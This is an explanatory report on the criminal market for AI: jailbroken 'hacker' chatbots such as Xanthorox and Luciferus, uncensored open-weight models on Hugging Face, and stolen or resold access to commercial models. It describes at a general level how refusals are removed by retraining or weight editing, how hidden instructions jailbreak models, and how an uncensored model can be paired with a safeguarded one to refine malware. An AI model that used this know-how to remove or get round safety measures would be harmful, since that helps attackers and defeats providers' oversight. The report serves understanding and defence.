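Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked the chatbot for code to load a hidden program and code to disguise a script. It wrote both well and included clear instructions. It was much less useful as a source of information. Its internet access setting only produced an error message, and it had no information about fairly recent vulnerabilities. It had no stolen data to offer, though it would write code to sort through such data. The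 maker threatened to close the account of anyone who used it to build phishing sites, so the researchers did not test that.

Xanthorox readily revealed its hidden instructions, which told it to ignore all moral limits and behave as a flirtatious woman. The researchers wondered why anyone would need to jailbreak their own model. When they asked the chatbot what it was, it repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers. Those answers alone were weak evidence, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its rules. Sancho and colleagues suspect that this is also why Xanthorox had no internet access, because visits to criminal websites might have led Google to notice the service. If so, customers paid $300 a month for a service that the seller had to limit to avoid detection by Google.

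ThreatDown still found a Xanthorox storefront in June 2026. By then it was presenting itself as a development platform.

The chatbot Luciferus appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026. Its seller pitched it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Researchers at the security company Sophos could not verify this. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that they suspected it was built on Alibaba's Qwen, but with low confidence. The researchers asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. They did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus will answer such a request but not whether the code works.

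The forum advertisement listed three tiers at $35, $55 and $75 a month. On the seller's own website, three tiers with different names cost $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos noted the discrepancy but didn't explain it. Each website price is about 37% below the corresponding forum price. If the tiers are the same products, this suggests that the seller used one price list and either discounted it uniformly on the website or marked it up for forum buyers. The forum post also offered a private model for a buyer's own project, priced according to the work.

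MessiahGPT, one of the services in Trellix's report, is much cheaper. It gives new users 50 free questions without registration, and paid plans start at $8 a month. The seller claims to have trained a model from scratch on unrestricted manuals and dark-web archives, and gives details of its internal design. Trellix at one point accepts that the service is not a jailbroken commercial model, but then concedes that outsiders can't verify the technical claims. The claims are hard to believe at that price because, as the Sophos researchers observed about such claims in general, training a new model takes a lot of expertise, data and computing power.

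The seller of APEX AI, which cost $100 a month, was more candid. He or she advertised it as ordinary artificial intelligence with "no magic" and told anyone who expected a finished virus from a single request to look elsewhere. Trellix also found a DarkGPT on Telegram that offered three free questions before payment. Trellix could not tell whether this was a local model or a wrapper, and its account does not link the service to the DarkGPT of 2023.

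| Service | Advertised price | What the seller claimed | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT variants, 2024–2025 | Typically €60–100 a month | An uncensored chatbot | Grok or Mixtral with hidden instructions |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Its own model on its own servers | Jailbroken Gemini, good at code, with no working web access |
| Kriminal | Free to $99 a month | Not a jailbreak of another company's model | Mainly Grok, with a jailbreak |
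| Luciferus | $35–75 a month on the forum, $22–47 on its website | Its own model with 120 billion parameters | Possibly Qwen; it wrote malware code, which the testers did not run |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | Its own model, trained without any rules | A live service with an unidentified model |
| APEX AI | $100 a month | Ordinary AI for professional hackers | No independent test of the service |

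Researchers could identify the models in the first three rows with some confidence, and each belonged to an established AI company. The models in the bottom three are still uncertain, and some may really be uncensored.

The price of a criminal chatbot is a poor guide to which model it runs on. Kriminal's cheapest subscription gives access to Grok for $12.99, while Xanthorox charged 23 times as much for a jailbroken Gemini. ThreatDown contrasts GhostGPT, which costs $50 a week, with free uncensored models that anyone can run at home without a provider recording the conversation. GhostGPT is sold through Telegram, and Rapid7 thinks it appeals to buyers because it is convenient and feels safe, since there is little independent evidence about how well it works.

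### A service with 200 paying customers

Researchers can usually study a criminal chatbot only by prompting it. But in 2026 somebody leaked the source code of one, and analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined it for a wider study of AI and cybersecurity. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reported their findings on 1 December without naming the service.

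The service ran on an open-weight model from Mistral. Its hidden instructions told the model to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The model composed its answers from publicly available cybersecurity articles, so customers were in effect paying for summaries of material they could have read for free.

The advertising had promised much more. *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (Antipov, 2026) describes two advertised features, automatic port scanning and the generation of polymorphic viruses, that the analysts found to be fictitious. A port scan checks which of a computer's network connections are open to outsiders, and a polymorphic virus keeps changing its form so that antivirus programs fail to recognise it. A tester who only had the chat window might have missed the deception, because a model can generate plausible-looking scan results without running a scan.

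The service had more than 4,000 registrations, and about 200 people had bought access, a conversion rate of about 5% or slightly less. Some of those who didn't buy were probably just curious, and some may have been researchers or journalists, so not all of them had seen through the product. One person can also register several times.

The published accounts don't include this service's prices or earnings, but they give a range of $60 to $700 for access to services of this type. If this service's prices fell within that range, and each of the 200 buyers paid once and got no refund, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000. The total would reach $140,000 only if every buyer paid the top price of $700, so the true amount is probably much closer to $12,000.

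CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), which covers a study of the trade, puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month. One seller had 200 customers, who at those prices would together have paid between $4,000 and $10,000 for one month. If all 200 had stayed for a year at $50 a month, the seller would have earned $120,000, but few are likely to have stayed that long for summaries of public articles.

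The maker of the original WormGPT also said it had roughly 200 paying customers. Both services had far fewer users than the free bots on FlowGPT. The leaked service's running costs are unknown. A business of this size might support one person for a while, but it could not have paid to train a new model.

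## How uncensored models are made, copied and put to use

A seller who cannot afford to train a model can download an uncensored one for free. Usually, a producer removes the refusals from an open-weight model, redistributors compress and repost the result, and developers build it into applications.

10a Labs traced all three steps in its September 2026 study. The researchers searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from January 2024 to early March 2026. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, and it labeled 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the counts are approximate.

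### Producers

A producer can retrain a model on examples in which it always answers, until it stops refusing. A producer can also edit the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

Neither method costs much. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Editing the weights tends to be even cheaper because it involves no training.

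10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, 61% of whom had published only one. The 22 busiest made 31% of the originals. Until late 2025, producers needed a working knowledge of how a model represents refusals internally. Then a free tool automated the work, and their combined output rose from an average of about 89 originals a month to about 338. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055 in four and a half months. About half of the people who used the tool published only one model, compared with 69–75% of those who retrained models.

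The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. 10a Labs linked 54% of new originals to it in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month, still well above 89 a month. Some of those may also have been made with it, since more than a third of the originals carried no information about which tool made them. The 89 is also an average over 22 months, so production may already have been higher when the tool appeared.

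In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

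Producers work on whatever models are popular. Meta's Llama is the most common starting point among Western models, and Alibaba's Qwen among Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed around half or a little below. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability, but found that several of the most productive accounts still worked mainly on Western models. About 41% of all repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fit on a good home computer.

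### Redistributors and the copies they leave

Redistributors make the models small enough for such computers by rounding the model's weights, which are numbers, so that they take up less space. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. At four bits, it takes up about 4 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

At least 1,011 accounts redistribute copies of uncensored models, and only 24% of the producers are among them. The redistributors take models from the producers' public pages, apparently without any arrangement with the producers. Three accounts made 4,205 of the 8,164 copies (52%). The largest, with 36% of the copies, uses a partly automated process and takes requests from the public.

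Sokhansanj found downloads even more concentrated. Across 8,608 repositories and 1,303 accounts, the top five accounts had 61% of the downloads and the top 20 had 86%. The paper's abstract gives about 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which can't be right because that would be 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone had 86%. 10a Labs repeats this error and also applies the figure to the number of models instead of downloads.

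Taking down a producer's page removes little because compressed copies remain under other accounts. Each copy is a complete model and keeps working if the original disappears. There are 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals, an average of about 2.4 copies each.

| What disappears | Copies left | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the producers' own pages | 8,164 | 2.4 |
| The second-largest redistributor | 7,228 | 2.1 |
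| The largest redistributor | 5,259 | 1.5 |
| The three largest redistributors | 3,959 | 1.1 |

Even the last row averages more than one copy per original, not counting the original itself, but the copies are very unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about 1.9. Some originals probably have no copies. By this calculation, most of the supply would survive, and popular models almost certainly would, but an obscure model might be lost with its producer's page.

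The scenario in the second row has already happened. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies of the 936 models persist, although it does not count them. People who had already downloaded a model would still have it, and many of the same models are available from a registry that Hugging Face does not control.

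10a Labs concludes that redistributors are the bottleneck, so acting against a few of them would do more than acting against the same number of producers. The figures support this in the short run, but it is less clear how long the effect would last, because compression is routine and others could repeat it as long as the original models stayed online. Acting against redistributors would also affect harmless work, since one of the three largest accounts mostly converts ordinary models, as do many of the smaller redistributors.

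Copies also spread to other hosting sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and searched five other platforms for them. It found 3,826, or 33%, nearly all on two Chinese platforms, one with 2,473 and the other with 1,670. According to the researchers, these sites mirror models from Hugging Face to expand their own collections, so much of the spread may be bulk copying by people with no particular interest in uncensored models. *Monet* (2026) documents similar mirroring among sites that host altered image models.

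### Applications

10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. The applications included 92 programs for sexual role-play or stories and nine dedicated malware generators. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark a project. That is an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

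Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install. About 30% of the applications use a single family of uncensored models, largely because the separate registry offers it by default and developers can add it with one command. Documentation for 43% of the applications mentions that registry, compared with 14% that mentions downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began months before the release of the automated tool for removing refusals, so the increase in original uncensored models that followed the release cannot have started it.

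10a Labs classed 411 of these applications, about a quarter, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It reports no category for plainly harmless programs, so "ambiguous" presumably includes most of the document processors. In one malicious example, a developer built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on the same widely available uncensored model. The developer added the criminal purpose through instructions, connected software and the interface, without altering the model further.

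*Consiglieres* reports a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent a week reading GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most to be benign and only 14, or 6%, to be malicious, even though they counted sexual role-play as malicious. The worst example was a chatbot that imitated Hitler, and they found no hacking tools. The study is older and smaller, which may explain some of the difference, but the two teams may also have applied very different standards. Human readers need to check the 25% figure before anyone relies on it.

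The same researchers looked for websites that ran on uncensored models. They identified the models behind 65 of 188 candidate sites, and 52 of those 65 used at least one uncensored model. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the sites, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About half of the 52 used models whose licences prohibit commercial use. One role-play service had more than 14,000 users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It had renamed its two uncensored models, which hid from customers that anyone could download them for free. The researchers found 183 accounts that mentioned having paid, and treat this as a minimum.

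*Consiglieres* describes 281 applications (52 websites and 229 GitHub projects) and classifies only 57 of them as malicious, although its abstract refers to hundreds of malicious applications. Most of the 57 are for sexual role-play.

Cybercrime forums account for a small part of the visible demand. A search of 16,106 listings on three forums found 32 that involved uncensored models. About 20 of these promoted applications, including criminal chatbots. In the other dozen, experienced members explained how to set up a free local alternative to paid criminal chatbots.

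Some companies sell uncensored models openly. The company that commissioned one from a hobbyist offers it alongside mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hobbyists have made 73 compressed copies of the commissioned model, and 77 GitHub repositories, including at least one WormGPT clone, use either that model or the company's service. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a startup removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and released the resulting model for security testing at the end of August 2026.

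### What counts as uncensored

Studies differ on how many uncensored models there are, partly because they count different things. Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words including "uncensored" and "unfiltered", but also "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 results may be models that nobody altered to remove refusals.

*Consiglieres* tries to identify uncensored models whose descriptions contain none of these words. It maps 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets in a graph that links each one to any others it was built from. If a model's description doesn't mention safeguards but lists a dataset full of harmful answers, the model is probably uncensored, and so are the copies and blends others make from it. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, then trained a neural network to extend the labels across the graph.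 Its precision on the labelled models was 98.9%, meaning that nearly all of those it called uncensored had that label. However, the labels came mainly from what the makers had written, not from tests of the models.

| Study | Data up to | What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Text models without adequate safeguards, as inferred from their ancestry | 11,598 |
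| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories of text models that matched a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories connected with removing safeguards, as classified by GPT-5 | 12,360 |

Much of the total in each study consists of duplicates. Of the 11,598 models in *Consiglieres*, 8,647 were compressed versions, or nearly three for each of the remaining 2,951. That ratio is fairly close to the 2.4 that 10a Labs found by a different method.

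The download figures in *Consiglieres* depend heavily on its definition of an uncensored model, which is any model that lacks proper filters and safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. The paper's most downloaded example, at almost 20 million, is the original Mistral 7B. Mistral AI released this general-purpose model in 2023 without any safety training, so it had no refusals to remove.

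Four of the other models in the top ten are early releases from EleutherAI, including GPT-J. Together with Mistral 7B, they account for about 50 million (28%) of the roughly 179 million downloads implied by the paper's average. Two more are Mistral AI's own instruction-following versions of its model. With those included, about 40% of the downloads were of models as their developers released them.

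The researchers' definition is reasonable for asking which models a criminal could use, since the maker of WormGPT used a model with no safety training. But it is a misleading measure of demand for models with the safeguards removed, because most people who downloaded Mistral 7B presumably wanted a small, capable model to build on. Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads is a better guide to that demand, though it leaves out the 10% of repositories with no download data and counts one person's repeated downloads separately. For comparison, a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads.

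Both teams also tested whether the models answered harmful requests. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to grade the answers and also graded a sample of 300 himself. The two sets of grades differed on compliance in only one case. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were blank or nonsensical, but the test did not measure whether the rest were accurate or useful.

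In *Consiglieres*, a sample of 84 uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests without a known refusal phrase, compared with 23% for a group of 22 safeguarded models. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of requests for adult content. Models described as uncensored therefore still refuse some requests. The startup's security-testing model, for example, declines to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to 商傳媒.

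### Arguments for and against

Security researchers have reason to want these models, since testing a company's defences can involve writing an exploit or a convincing phishing email, and a mainstream chatbot may refuse to write either. Schwartz told NPR that models without safeguards also help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested that police could use one to simulate a possible terrorist attack.

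Judging by their makers' descriptions, more uncensored models are meant for fiction than for hacking. *Consiglieres* counted 3,446 models for sexual or other adult role-play and 2,369 for adult storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medical advice and anatomy. The paper lists all of these as "malicious functionalities". That label is hard to defend for a model that answers questions about anatomy or writes erotica about invented adults, though it is easier to defend for some of the role-play, which involves children.

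Privacy is a weaker argument for removing a model's refusals, because an unaltered open-weight model run at home also keeps conversations away from the provider. Removing the refusals matters only if the unaltered model refuses something that the person wants to discuss.

The developer of the automated tool mainly objects that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which he told NPR creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He compared AI models to search engines, which criminals also use, and argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, their advantage would become permanent. The security-testing startup instead appeals to developers frustrated by safeguards they find too cautious, such as those on Anthropic's Fable 5.

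The main argument against uncensored models is that they give everyone the same help and nobody monitors how it is used. NPR relayed a report that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research how much explosive would destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to bypass a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the automated tool. These are anecdotes, and the first is an unverified boast, but better evidence will be hard to get.

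Hunter worried more about models encouraging users than about the information they provide. He described altered models that cheerfully praised a plan to build a bomb, and feared how such praise might affect an isolated person. The tool developer's comparison with a search engine does not apply to this concern, because a search engine would return the instructions without the praise.

Much of the disagreement is about how much an uncensored model adds to what a malicious person could get without it. Someone with a working jailbreak can often get similar help from a stronger commercial model, at the risk of losing the account. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap had shortened. As open-weight models improve, their uncensored versions become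 more useful to both security testers and attackers.

People can also combine an uncensored model with a more capable one that still has its safeguards. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers produced basic malware with an uncensored model and then used a more capable, safeguarded model to refine it into ransomware. The uncensored model did not need to be very good, because it only had to do the part the better model would have refused.

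Developers could limit the harm by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything new, so a model that was never trained on material about weapons would have less dangerous information to give. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving material out works better for complex subjects, such as weapons development, than for simple ones, such as offensive language. Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have been less durable, and people have reversed them with fewer than 100 training examples.

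### What the hosting sites require

According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, Hugging Face's content policy bans content for breaking into or damaging computer systems, attempts to distribute or generate malicious code, terrorist content, sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without consent or used for harassment. The site can remove material and suspend accounts.

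ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* also quotes a rule that, before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this as a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

These rules concern what content is for and what it depicts. A model advertised for cyberattacks plainly breaks them, but a general-purpose model that simply no longer refuses requests does not clearly break them. *Consiglieres* nevertheless treats uploading any uncensored model as a violation. Hugging Face could come to agree, since its policy allows it to moderate other types of content as machine learning develops.

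In practice, Hugging Face depends largely on users to report problems. Its *Moderation* page explains that a report about a repository opens a public discussion. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which introduced the current approach, the company said it preferred users and authors to settle conflicts between themselves and would intervene "only when necessary". That may work for a dispute over a misleading description, but it is less suited to uncensored models, because the author and the people downloading the model usually want the same thing.

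*Consiglieres* reports that Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 models, or 16.5%, as violating its policy. The researchers counted models whose pages carried a "Not For All Audiences" label. But Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the label as a tag in a repository's own description, meant to spare visitors violent or sexual content they did not ask for. The label is a content warning that a model's author can add, so the 16.5% does not show how often Hugging Face enforced its rules, and the true enforcement rate could be much lower.

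More recent reports also suggest light enforcement. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (OECD, 2026) reports that regulators in the EU and Britain have begun to look at the site's moderation of image-editing models.

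GitHub has a more workable test for applications. Its policy, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, prohibits uses such as making sexual images of people without their consent, and GitHub judges each project in context. Moderators can consider how its developer has configured and marketed it, its documentation, the sites it links to and the kind of help its maintainers give. 10a Labs likewise found that an application's documentation reveals more about its use than a model's page does. A redistributor's page for a compressed model may give moderators little more to judge than the original model's name and a list of file sizes.

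Governments have so far left most of this to the sites. In 2026 the US introduced a voluntary framework for checking new models before release, but 商傳媒 reports that it does not cover open models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Reacting to the startup's release, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it shocking that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any oversight. Stricter rules at Hugging Face might not end the supply. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that he was already working to keep it available in case the large platforms took uncensored models down.

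## How access to commercial models is stolen and resold

An uncensored model is free, but someone who needs help with a large program will usually get more from Claude or ChatGPT. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that attackers mostly use AI models as everyone else does, to research a subject or fix faulty code. Much of what criminals ask for would not trigger a refusal, so they often need an account but no jailbreak.

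An account in somebody else's name lets a buyer get around bans and country restrictions, and it usually costs much less than one opened in the normal way. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude cost $200 a month, and customers whose programs reach a model through a key pay by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. Providers also limit usage, ban people who break the rules and refuse to serve some countries.

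### Where the access comes from

A stolen key is valuable partly because many providers bill customers after use and don't cap usage, since a cap could interrupt a customer's work. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a thief can therefore use or resell an enormous number of tokens before the owner notices.

Thieves find some keys on public websites and get others from infostealers, malware that copies login data from infected computers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a batch of this data that someone released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Kirk's team at Okta, a login security company, found data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries, including dozens of working keys and thousands of valid session tokens. Session tokens keep a person logged in, so anyone who copies one can enter the account without a password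 or a second login step. Not all of these tokens opened AI accounts, because Okta's figures include general logins for Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that infostealers have also begun to search the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may hold keys in plain text.

Another source is the free trial credit that cloud companies and providers give new customers, which fraudsters collect by opening accounts in bulk. Kirk's main example is Poison Claude, a service that resells Anthropic's models using $100 bonus credits from Amazon Web Services. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users. If each used only $10 of tokens, they would exhaust about 90 of these credits, so the operators need a steady supply of new accounts. Another reseller claimed to be using startup credits, which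 are much larger, up to $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google.

To show the scale of the fraudulent sign-ups, Kirk reports that Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to register for free trials at an AI video company over one month in 2026. The attempts came from just 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. Kirk does not report how many succeeded.

Resellers can also divide a paid subscription among many customers. dshr (2026) describes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which used $200 subscriptions until they reached their limits. The Anthropic subscription provided tokens that would have cost about $8,000 at the official API price, and the OpenAI subscription provided about $14,000 worth. A reseller who used the full Anthropic allowance could charge 2.5% of the API price and still recover the $200. Resellers can therefore offer very large discounts without stealing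 anything, although they would be breaking the provider's rules.

The last source is hijacked cloud computing. Sysdig, a cloud security company, defines "LLMjacking" as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials, keys or exposed connections. It dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. An intruder in a company's cloud account can use the commercial models available there, or rent processors at the company's expense and run an open-weight model on them. Mitchell describes an intruder who found an exposed GitHub access token, did some of both, and then asked for a larger allowance of processors.

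SiliconANGLE reports that a group with alleged links to China is suspected of running open-weight models inside victims' cloud accounts. In such a case, no model provider sees the requests. The victim's cloud company might notice the processor use, but it has no obvious reason to look at the conversations.

### Suppliers, resellers and customers

Stealing keys and selling access require different skills, and different people often do them. One supplier of stolen keys is UNC6780, Google's name for a criminal group that tampers with widely used software. In March 2026 the group claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect to several providers' models. LiteLLM handles the keys for all of those providers, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the attack could have exposed many of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime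 Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals.

Some resellers pass on a login. Others put many accounts behind a relay, which gives each customer a new key and forwards the customer's requests through whichever account still works. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* lists three ways of packaging access: a subscription account, a set number of tokens, or a set number of requests of any length. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that resellers mostly use open-source relay programs that businesses also use to spread work across several keys.

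Customers range from people who want a cheap coding assistant to government hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group, known for targeting governments in South and Southeast Asia, using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Other customers build products with the access they buy. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an automated hacking tool for sale on criminal forums that runs on stolen keys. Xanthorox also depended on commercial models. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group linked services of this kind to what it called a thriving black market in keys, since anyone who wants to misuse a commercial model on a large scale needs a supply of them.

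Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices. In late September 2026, the Financial Times reported that researchers at Google had found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on dark-web markets at up to 97% off, according to the summary in 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Access Becomes New Commodity for Cybercriminals* (2026) covers the same article in less detail.

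At a 97% discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6. A seller who paid full price for the account would have to share it among more than 30 buyers to break even, so an individual account at that price is probably stolen, fraudulently opened or fake. The 97% figure is the largest discount the researchers found, and the summary gives no average.

Some of these sellers offer "guaranteed access", meaning they supply new credentials at no extra charge if the provider bans the account. The offer makes sense only if the seller has spare accounts or doesn't intend to honour it. In 凤凰网's account of their findings, neither Google's researchers nor the Financial Times seems to have tested whether sellers keep the promise.

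Prices have risen despite the discounts. Mitchell reports that Google found average marketplace prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, as demand grew for credentials to Gemini, Claude and coding tools. He doesn't give the prices themselves, so the accounts may still be cheap.

### The Storm-2139 case

The fullest public account of a resale chain comes from a lawsuit. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service. In late July 2024 it discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. They had collected the keys from public websites. In December Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

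Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group it calls Storm-2139 into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote tools for abusing AI services. The providers were resellers with no models of their own. They adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. The users then generated images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

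Microsoft alleges that the group altered what the services would do so that customers could get around the safeguards, then resold the stolen access along with detailed instructions for producing forbidden content. The usage was charged to the account of a company that had left its key exposed.

The court let Microsoft seize a website the operation depended on. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were, and somebody posted what was supposedly one member's real name. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys, possibly worth millions of dollars. The sender may have been trying to hurt a rival, so these figures are poor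 evidence of the group's size.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It described them as the primary developers of the tools, but its diagram of the group shows only one as a creator and the other three as resellers. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but did not name them because doing so might have interfered with criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer members of the group to the police in the United States and abroad.

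The infighting shows that some members were frightened and willing to inform on each other. Microsoft regards it as proof that legal action is a deterrent, but it is harder to tell whether the abuse declined, because Microsoft gave no figures for misuse before and after it seized the website. Microsoft also wrote its description of the group to support its own lawsuit.

### Resale to countries that providers do not serve

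Many buyers of resold access have no interest in crime but live in countries where they cannot open an account, above all China. American providers do not offer their models there, and Anthropic has also barred Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan through ordinary payment apps and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

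Low prices also attract customers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a report by the think tank ChinaTalk that Claude tokens sell in China for as little as a tenth of the usual price. It describes the vendors as operating in a legal grey area, but Feldman and his co-authors call the resale illegal and argue that the US government already has the means to pursue it. Kirk notes that many resellers have professional-looking websites, and that some users may not realise they are breaking the provider's terms.

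Criminal and grey-market resale differ much more in what the customers want than in where the access comes from. According to Willison, resellers in the mostly Chinese relay market abuse free trials and route requests through other companies' unprotected customer-service bots. Some use stolen credit cards, or pay and then have the bank reverse the payment. Access bought with a stolen card could go to a programmer in Shanghai who doesn't know about the theft, and a ransomware group could be using a subscription that the reseller paid for.

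A relay set up to get round a national block can also become a source of stolen keys for criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that attackers regularly steal keys by exploiting publicly known flaws in relay software popular with people who face censorship.

Some customers want the model's answers for distillation, which means training a new model on the output of a better one. Google's terms forbid this without permission. Mitchell reports that some distillation campaigns against Google's models have involved more than 100 million prompts, and that the people behind them used relays, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide where the requests came from.

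Providers have tried to close the grey market with stricter identity checks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes research by Zilan Qian suggesting that each new check has created a market for ways to evade it but has not reduced unauthorised access overall.

### Cheap models under expensive names

A customer who sends requests through a relay cannot see which model answers them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. The researchers compared the services' answers with those of known models, much as Lin and colleagues did with criminal chatbots, and found that model substitution was widespread among the services they audited.

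One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open-weight model small enough for a good home computer. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini and seemed to supply a small version of Qwen. Not every substitution was a downgrade. The first service sold Gemini 2.0 Flash at about seven times the official price, and its answers matched those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

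Resold access can be much worse than official access. Tom's Hardware cites an audit of 17 services by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, in which accuracy on a medical test was 37% through resold access and nearly 84% through the official service.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why it is difficult for buyers to catch a cheating seller by asking a few hard questions. Buyers normally see only the text of the answers and sometimes the probabilities the model gave to each token. Sellers can send only some requests to the cheap model, or use the genuine model for any standard test they recognise. They can also run a compressed copy of the right model, whose answers may differ only slightly.

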